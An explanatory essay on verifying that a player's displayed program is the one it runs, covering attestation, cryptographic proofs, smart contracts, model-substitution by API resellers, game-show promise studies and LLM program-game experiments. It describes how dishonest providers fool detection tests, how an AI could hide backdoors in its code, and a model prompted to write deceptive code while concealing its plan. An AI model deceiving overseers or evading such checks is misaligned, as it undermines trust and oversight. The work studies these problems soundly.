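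The third claim can fail even if the first two are true. Player 1 could use a second program to add a space to player 2's text before CliqueBot reads it. CliqueBot would then find a difference and defect. Player 1 would get 4 despite having run the displayed code and made the move it returned.

A player can also cheat when the agreed program randomises. Suppose the program cooperates with its own copies half the time, so that each player averages 2. If player 1 secretly runs it ten times, at least one run will almost always output "defect", and by choosing that run player 1 will average about 2.5. Evidence for the third claim must therefore cover the program's input, its random numbers and how many times it ran.

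### Watching the other player's computer

The most direct check is to inspect the hardware. An inspector could attach instruments to the processor, copy the contents of its memory and reconstruct the program from them. This might work for one small machine, but a large AI system runs on many machines at once. It could perhaps run on a single chip for the inspection, but the inspector would learn little about any copies it kept elsewhere. Inspection may also expose secrets unrelated to the game.

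Player 1 could instead keep detailed logs, which player 2 could examine at any time and compare with the displayed code and player 1's behaviour. Good logs can show that a certain program is running, but not that it is the only one, because a second program needn't write to the log.

Player 2 could try to rule out a second program by using up player 1's spare computing power. If player 1's computers can do 100 units of work per second and the agreed program needs 40, player 2 could demand that the other 60 go to puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, leaving nothing for a second program. But player 2 would have to know player 1's true capacity, and player 1 might have a faster way of solving the puzzles. Having no spare capacity would also leave player 1 vulnerable, so it may refuse unless player 2 is much more powerful. The method would not work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because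 a program that always defects needs almost no computing power.

A more ambitious proposal is for the players to build a new agent together, at a site neither controls, and let it act for both of them. Both could watch the construction, so neither would have to inspect a machine that the other controls. They would still need to agree on the agent's goals, trust the tools and parts they used, and give the agent control of their moves. The agent could then choose mutual cooperation, much as Tennenholtz's shared computer could if it had the authority to carry out the players' strategies. If either player could still make its own move, it could defect even after the joint agent had chosen cooperation.

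### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* is a method by which a chip reports to someone elsewhere which program it has loaded. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, or secure enclave, a protected area of the chip whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. It typically works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and vouches for the public key that goes with it.
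2. The owner loads a program into the protected area, and the chip computes a *hash* of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes a single character.
3. The verifier sends a new random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hash and the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the displayed program.

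This is good evidence that the chip has loaded the displayed code. To link the code to its output, the program can create a signing key inside the protected area and have the chip include the matching public key in the report. Anyone can then recognise the program's output by its signature.

The second claim needs something more, because the owner may still discard the signed output and do something else. If the moves are payments and a bank will make only those the program has signed, the owner can't substitute a different move. For the third claim, the program should also sign the text it read, so that player 2 can see whether someone altered it. If the program randomises, its random numbers should come from a source the owner doesn't control.

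Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that attestation shifts trust from the machine's operator to the hardware manufacturer. They add that verifiers need open-source software and a reliable way to obtain the correct hashes. Stiennon would go further and combine secure enclaves with audits of chip factories and checks on the software that starts the machine.

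Researchers have also repeatedly found ways around the protections of secure hardware, some of which require physical access to the machine. This is a serious limitation here because the owner, whom the other player has reason to suspect, has the best physical access. An owner who extracted a chip's signing key could sign reports about programs that never ran, and attestation would then detect none of that owner's decoys.

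Protection slows a program moderately, by an amount that depends on the workload. Cai and colleagues ran a small language model on an NVIDIA H100 chip with and without protection. Protection reduced the text produced per second by 15.38% when the system handled one request at a time, but by only 2.88% when it handled 64 at once. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4–8% loss on the same type of chip, and the loss shrank as the workload grew. Individual users may notice a larger slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that they waited about 21% longer for answers from one model and 27–30% longer from another.

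*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss of 1–3% on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips with careful configuration, but 30–40% with standard software settings. Both authors work for Confidential.ai. The reporting itself seems to add very little to the slowdown. *EnclaveX* (2026) attributes the slowdown to extra copying between protected and unprotected memory, and finds that its own attestation software added nothing to it.

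### Proofs of computation

Cryptography offers a check that doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer. A player can prove that a given program, run on a given input, produces a given output. In outline:

1. The player fixes the program and the input, and publishes a hash of any part it wants to keep secret.
2. It runs the program and records every step.
3. It translates the record into a large set of equations that hold only if each step followed the program's rules.
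4. It produces a short proof that it knows a solution to these equations.
5. The verifier checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the program again.

With *probabilistically checkable proofs*, the verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen places in the proof, because any error in the computation would show up almost everywhere in the proof. With a *zero-knowledge* proof, a player could prove something about its program without revealing the secret parts.

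Such a proof would add almost nothing for CliqueBot, because player 2 can already work out the output from the text. Proofs are more useful if part of a program is secret, or if the program is too large for the reader to run.

These proofs are also useful to whoever carries out the moves. If the bank in the previous example accepts only payments that come with a valid proof, player 1 can't change the result by running other code. A program that doesn't randomise has only one correct output for each input, so the second and third claims both hold if the bank knows which input to expect.

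The players still have to trust the mathematical assumptions behind the proof and the software that checks it. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce proofs. Cai and colleagues describe this overhead as substantial for large language models and consider it lower for secure hardware. It should matter much less for a program that only compares two texts.

None of these methods guarantees that the reader has understood the code. *Proof of Collusion* raises the possibility that AI systems could give their own programs backdoors that no reader could find with a realistic amount of computing. Such a program might defect when given a secret trigger, even if the code shown is the code that runs. A neural network has much more room to hide a backdoor than a short program like CliqueBot.

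### Letting a smart contract make the move

The players can avoid the gap between output and move if a public smart contract runs both programs and makes both moves. Suppose each player owns a digital item that is worth 1 to itself and 3 to the other player. Keeping the item is defection and handing it over is cooperation, and the payoffs are then the standard ones. The players could proceed like this:

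1. Both transfer their items to the contract and publish hashes of their programs, so that neither can pick a program after reading the other's.
2. Both publish the programs themselves, and the contract checks them against the hashes. If a player refuses, both get their items back.
3. The computers in the network run each program on the other's text and agree on the results.
4. The contract hands over or returns each item accordingly.

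This supports all three claims. Everyone can see which code ran and what it read, and the players no longer hold the items, so they can't overrule the result. If both submit CliqueBot, each ends up with the item it values at 3. In this simple case, a contract that just swapped the two items would do equally well, but programs become useful when the players want more complicated conditions.

The players must trust that enough of the network's operators follow its rules and that the contract has no errors. They also need to check that nobody can replace the contract's code later, since some contracts allow this and their published code may then be a decoy too. Running the contract is expensive because the players pay for many computers to repeat every step. They can afford to have it compare two short texts, but not run a large language model. A player could instead run a large program on its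 own machine and send the contract the output with a short cryptographic proof.

The contract must also be able to make the move. It can transfer digital property, but it can't withdraw an army or deliver goods. For moves outside the network, it must rely on reports backed by collateral, as in Hubáček and Yeo's scheme.

### Do model providers serve the model they advertise?

Customers of language-model services already face a version of the decoy problem. They usually reach a model through an *API*, an interface through which their software sends requests and receives answers. The provider names the model, but customers see only the text that comes back. The advertised model corresponds to the displayed program, and the model that answers corresponds to the running program. A provider can save money by charging for an expensive model and running a cheaper one.

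Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three services using LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-source model. One model sold as GPT-5-mini resembled GPT-5, so not every mismatch was a downgrade. Zhang and colleagues stress that such a match doesn't prove which model was running, or that the provider meant to deceive anyone.

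Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which offer models from several companies through one interface. Their classifier recognised 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97%. The researchers interpret the low percentages as a sign that some gateways may have substituted another model.

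#### Detection and false-alarm rates

To see how reliable their tests were, Zhang and colleagues set up six services, three honest and three that secretly used another model. They tried LLMmap and *model equality testing*, which tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. A check on both players can support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if the quantity in the last column below is at least 1.

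| Test | Detection rate d | False-alarm rate f | 3d − 2f |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 95% | 3% | 2.79 |
| Model equality testing | 81% | 5% | 2.35 |

Both tests are far better than they need to be. If LLMmap's error rates also held for the commercial services, we would expect fewer than one false alarm among the 11 mismatches.

But the three dishonest services did not try to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues consider providers that do. A provider can exploit the recognisable-test problem by spotting likely test questions and sending only those to the advertised model, which can reduce the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. It can also use the cheaper model for only some requests, chosen at random. When one answer in five came from a compressed version of the advertised model, equality testing flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

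Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for such mixtures. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, corrects for settings that affect all the answers alike, and counts the answers that are still highly unusual. In trials with 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in API charges, it flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Mei and colleagues also simulated dishonest providers by mixing in answers from other models. With a tenth of the answers replaced, the test caught the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the test never caught the mixture.

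Someone who cheats less often also gains less, so a weaker check may be enough. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma displays the agreed program but overrides it and defects with probability $y$, and a check flags this player with probability $d_y$. An original calculation with the standard payoffs shows that honesty is the better choice if

$$d_y - f \ge \frac{y(1-f)}{3}.$$

To deter a player from defecting a tenth of the time, the check needs to flag that player only about 3 percentage points more often than an honest one. If replaced answers stand for secret defections, the test by Mei and colleagues meets this condition in 15 of its 16 settings, whether 5%, 10% or 25% of answers are replaced. It fails at all three levels in the remaining setting, so a deceiver who knew this would choose that setting's substitute. With 25% replaced there, the test catches 7% of mixtures and would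 need to catch about 8.5%.

Differences between honest providers can also cause false alarms. When Cai and colleagues set models to always choose the most likely next word, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the same model. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that tests based on text can falsely accuse honest providers, and instead looks at which software tools a model selects. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its evaluation.

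Even the right model can behave like a different one. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, all three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash passed LLMmap's test, but they answered only about 37% of questions from a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering. If so, the resellers ran the advertised model and gave customers its output, but their settings had changed the answers.

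## Does cooperation collapse in experiments?

In Nash equilibrium, nobody cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the players say or show beforehand. Few of the students in Charness's experiment cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, despite their promises. But on a British television show with far more money at stake, about half of the contestants cooperated.

### Promises on television

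*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied the final round of this show, *Golden Balls*, using data on 574 contestants in 287 episodes broadcast between 2007 and 2009. Two finalists, who had never met before the show, each choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Jackpots ranged from £2.85 to £100,150, with a mean of £13,416 and a median of £4,300. Before choosing, the finalists talk briefly and can promise whatever they like.

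This is a weak form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one contestant steals, the other gets nothing whether they split or steal, so it is also a Nash equilibrium for one to split while the other steals. Up to half of all contestants could therefore split without contradicting the theory. Mutual splitting is the only outcome that is not an equilibrium, because each player could then double their money by stealing.

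53% of contestants split. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if each contestant had split with that probability regardless of opponent.

| Outcome | Share of episodes | If choices were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both split | 31% | 28% |
| One splits, one steals | 44% | 50% |
| Both steal | 25% | 22% |

The 31% is the clearest departure from Nash play. But cooperating is easier here than with the standard payoffs, where a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1.

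About half of the contestants (53%) explicitly promised to split. After allowing for age, sex, jackpot size and other factors, van den Assem and colleagues found that those who promised were about 31 percentage points more likely to split, which made a promise the best single predictor of cooperation. As a rough estimate, if the same gap applied to everyone, about 67% of those who promised and 36% of the others would have split, so about a third of promises would have been false.

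Contestants who heard a promise were 8 points less likely to split, although this difference falls just short of statistical significance. A player who cares only about money has a reason to react this way. Stealing gains half the jackpot whenever the other player splits, so with the median jackpot it gains an average of about £1,450 against someone who has promised and £780 against someone who hasn't.

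By contrast, David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, as van den Assem and colleagues describe it, found more cooperation when the other player had made an explicit, non-binding promise. It isn't clear why the television contestants differ.

Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven studied a similar Dutch show in 2010, with a median jackpot of €1,683. They too found that contestants who promised to cooperate were more likely to do so, but only if the host hadn't asked for the promise. Like the British contestants, the Dutch ones were no more cooperative after hearing a promise.

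Wording also matters. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) found that contestants on a high-stakes game show who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate. The study's premise is that people who plan to defect dislike lying outright, so they prefer statements they can later interpret as true, such as "You can trust me" instead of "I will split".

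CliqueBot's text is conditional, but anyone can check whether its condition was met, so its owner can't use the condition as an excuse. But players often only imply that the code they show will choose their move, and a player who never says "this is what I will run" has left room for a malleable lie. Asking for an explicit statement might discourage some human players from using decoys. It wouldn't deter a player who doesn't mind lying, though, and the Dutch results suggest that statements made on request may not be very reliable.

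### Why do people keep some of their promises?

One explanation is that people dislike lying, as in the models where deception carries a penalty. *Malleable Lies* supports this, because defectors who didn't mind lying would have no reason to avoid a plain promise. Players were also mostly honest in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), where they had to agree on one of two options. Each got 1 from their favourite and either 0.65 or 0.9 from the other, and only they knew which. In one version, only one player could send a message about this value. A sender whose value was 0.9 would gain by claiming it was 0.65, because the pair would then be more likely to choose the sender's favourite. Yet players told the truth about 80% of the time across this version and one in which both sent messages.

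A player could gain at most 0.1 from this lie, so even a slight dislike of lying would prevent it. By contrast, a contestant on *Golden Balls* who expects the other to split can double their winnings by breaking a promise. Cabrales and colleagues also cite research showing that lying aversion fades with experience, and a meta-analysis which concluded that people want both to be honest and to be *seen* as honest. If nobody could discover a player's decoy, the player would have only the first motive for avoiding it.

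People also don't object equally to every kind of lie. In the earlier rounds of *Golden Balls*, contestants can lie about the contents of balls that only they can see. Among the finalists, 41% had done so in the first round and 36% in the second. These lies didn't predict whether a contestant would steal, and opponents didn't punish them in the final. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that contestants accept such lies as part of the game, like bluffing in poker. If players saw decoys the same way, lying aversion would do little to prevent them.

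Van den Assem and colleagues point out that the link between promises and cooperation doesn't prove that promising *causes* cooperation. People who already intend to split may be more willing to say so. The Dutch results fit this reading, because when the host asks everyone for a promise, promising no longer separates those who would volunteer one from those who wouldn't. But people may also feel less bound by a promise that someone else asked them to make.

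#### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Cooperation after a conversation would be less surprising if people could recognise each other's intentions, as Bachi and colleagues assume in their model of real talk. Suppose contestants on *Golden Balls* split unless they recognised that their opponent was going to steal. Even if they never suspected an honest opponent, they would have to recognise at least half of all thieves to keep stealing from being more profitable than splitting.

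People don't seem to be nearly that good at recognizing who will cooperate. In another study by Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, viewers watched clips from the Dutch show and estimated how likely each contestant was to cooperate. Their estimates were only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who didn't. The outcomes on *Golden Balls* also suggest little recognition, because both players split only slightly more often than if they had chosen independently. Van den Assem and colleagues found almost no sign that contestants used their opponents' age, sex or other characteristics to predict what those opponents would do, although some of these characteristics were related to cooperation.

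#### Are they playing a Prisoner's Dilemma at all?

The payoffs shown in an experiment may not be the payoffs that people care about. Suppose a player dislikes defecting against a cooperator as much as losing $g$ from its payoff. This works like a penalty for successful deception, except that it applies even if the player promised nothing. If $g$ is 2, for example, the player cooperates when it thinks the opponent is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Two such players are playing a stag hunt, and unverified messages can help them reach the better equilibrium.

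There is good evidence that many people have preferences of roughly this kind. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2024) reports an experiment with eight versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moved after the other. Most second movers returned cooperation in some versions and defected in others. They were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less or hurt the first mover more.

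The television results fit this explanation only in part. Contestants whose opponent had earlier voted to remove them from the show were about 21 points less likely to split, so they cared whom they were dealing with. But people who want to cooperate when their opponent does should respond to a promise that predicts cooperation, and these contestants didn't. Some may have split just to look generous in front of a large audience, particularly if they expected to get nothing anyway.

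About 73% of contestants split when the jackpot was no more than £500. The rate fell to around 45% for larger jackpots, then stayed roughly level above £1,500. Stealing gains over 30 times as much from a £50,000 jackpot as from a £1,500 one, so a fixed aversion to lying or stealing can't explain why cooperation hardly changed. Among contestants who still split, the aversion either grows with the amount taken or is very large.

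The ability to detect intentions is the weakest of these explanations. Dislike of lying and concern for the other player are harder to tell apart, because contestants decided for themselves what to promise. In program games, cooperation that comes from concern for the other player should survive when nobody shows any code, while cooperation that comes from dislike of lying should appear only when players regard showing a decoy as a lie.

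### Stated intentions and real ones

*Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to separating what players say from what they choose. At the University of Nottingham, 312 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, earning about £14 each, including a £10 fee for attending. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another with the same partner. The computer reversed each player's move with probability 1/8, so a partner who saw a defection couldn't be sure the player had meant it. In some sessions, players sent a message stating which move they had chosen. They could lie, but the computer never altered the message.

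Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3 points in the low-return version or 4 in the high-return version.

| | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **High return, first round** | 47% | 60% |
| **High return, all rounds** | 33% | 44% |
| **Low return, first round** | 39% | 28% |
| **Low return, all rounds** | 25% | 21% |

Most messages were honest, though players lied more in the low-return version. Messages increased cooperation only in the high-return version, where simple strategies such as "cooperate until someone defects" could already make cooperation an equilibrium, so players faced something like a stag hunt. In the low-return version, such strategies couldn't support cooperation, and messages if anything seem to have reduced it.

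Cooperation could have been an equilibrium even with the low return if players had been able to see each other's true intentions. Arechar and colleagues discuss work from 2015 in which some of the same researchers revealed those intentions. Most players then responded to what their partner had intended and ignored what the computer had done. Revealing true intentions helped with the low return, but letting players report their own intentions didn't.

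This resembles the difference between code that players know is genuine and code that might be a decoy. The comparison is imperfect because these players met repeatedly and could punish a liar in later rounds. That should make lying less attractive than in a one-shot game, yet unverified messages still failed.

### Programs that search for a promise

Programmers have held tournaments in which the entries read each other's code. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan recalled taking part in one organised through Manifold, a prediction-market site. Entrants wrote short JavaScript programs, and programs that ran too long were disqualified. Many entries searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that meant "I will cooperate with you", cooperated if they found it and otherwise defected.

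The code in such a tournament is genuine, but the promise written in it is still cheap talk. It has no effect on what the program does, so anyone can add it to a program that always defects. Suppose ten programs containing the promise play each other once with the standard payoffs. Nine cooperate with any program that contains the promise, and the tenth always defects. The defector gets 4 from every game, or 36 in total. Each of the others gets 3 from each of eight games and 0 from its game against the defector, or 24 in total.

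Something like this may have happened in an earlier tournament, around 2014. Oesterheld recalled that many of its programs looked for particular words, and he thought the winner contained such words but defected anyway. This account rests only on his memory, but the result is what one would expect.

The tenth program runs the code it displays, so it isn't a decoy. It fools its opponents because they read only one part of it. To them, a switch from cooperation to defection is an undetectable deviation, just as it is when a decoy hides the code that runs.

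Reading more of the code can protect a player when the code is genuine. CliqueBot, for example, compares the entire text with its own, so it detects any added defection. But reading a decoy more closely doesn't help, because the instructions that matter aren't in it.

Filan thought that a simple search was better than nothing when programs had to be short and fast. He realised afterwards that entrants, who could submit up to three programs and bet on the result, could have done better by entering two programs that cooperated only with their third and betting on the third. The rankings in such tournaments may therefore be a poor guide to which program a single player should choose.

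### Language models as programmers

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. In their main experiment, two copies of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program to play a ten-round game. The copies then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs. Each pair did this ten times, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times independently.

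One of the games was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

The researchers gave the models one of three goals: to maximise their score, to do so cooperatively, or to do so with deception where it helped. In the prompt for deception, they pointed out that the opponent would see the code and that its logic or presentation could mislead the opponent. They also told the model to leave its plan for the deception out of the code.

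#### Did the deceptive programs succeed?

Some models wrote deceptive programs. GPT-4o, another language model, classified each program after reading both its code and the private plan behind it. Models with the deceptive goal tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead, more than rarely.

In one run of the Coin Game, a deceptive model planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, the model planned to copy parts of the opponent's code so that the program looked "harmless and familiar", add a simple function that was never used, and write comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of a basic strategy. The finished program kept the copied parts and uninformative names but left out the unused function and the comments. A careful reader could still have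 worked out what it did, because the prediction was in the code.

The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents in either game, and they exploited the cooperative models only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from any starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. Duclaux and colleagues' simulations also had more than one stable outcome, but their programs came from a fixed list.

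We can learn less about displayed code from these results than one might expect. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten contests, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. A program in a ten-round game can respond to its opponent's earlier moves, which a decoy can't hide, whereas in a one-shot game it can judge its opponent only by the code.

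#### How well do the models read code?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether language models could understand 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they had scrambled all the names. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

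Newer models may do better, but a deceiver can look for one of the few programs that they misread. Genuine code can therefore mislead a reader too, though checking that it is genuine at least gives the reader a chance to find the problem.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. Pairs of these programs, written independently, played 20 rounds in each of ten runs. They cooperated in 85.5% of all moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases in which both had cooperated in the previous round. CliqueBots written independently would probably have defected throughout.

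But the instructions suggested some very simple tests, such as counting how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appeared in the opponent's code. A defector could pass these tests as easily as it could add a promise. The experiment didn't include a defector, since both players always had the same cooperative instructions.

#### Decoys remain untested here

In all of these experiments with language models, the submitted code was the code that ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list perfect transparency among their study's limitations. When a model wrote a new program, it saw only its opponent's *previous* one, so the opponent could switch to a less cooperative program in the next contest. But the new program received the opponent's current code once play began, and could have detected the switch by checking that code.

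None of the experiments described here, with people or with programs, let players show one program and run another. The language-model experiment could allow this with a small change. Each model would write two programs, one to show the opponent and one to make the moves. The game should last a single round, so that programs couldn't respond to earlier moves, and cooperating with a defector should earn less than defecting against one.

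Researchers could then compare this version with one in which the code shown had to match the code that ran, and one in which players saw no code. If cooperation was equally common with decoys allowed and with no code, showing code without guaranteeing that it would run would not be increasing cooperation. If cooperation was more common with decoys allowed than with no code, the models' plans would help to show whether they avoided decoys because they objected to lying or because they hadn't thought of using one. Researchers would also need to vary the prompts, since feints were rare in the original experiment unless the researchers had invited deception.
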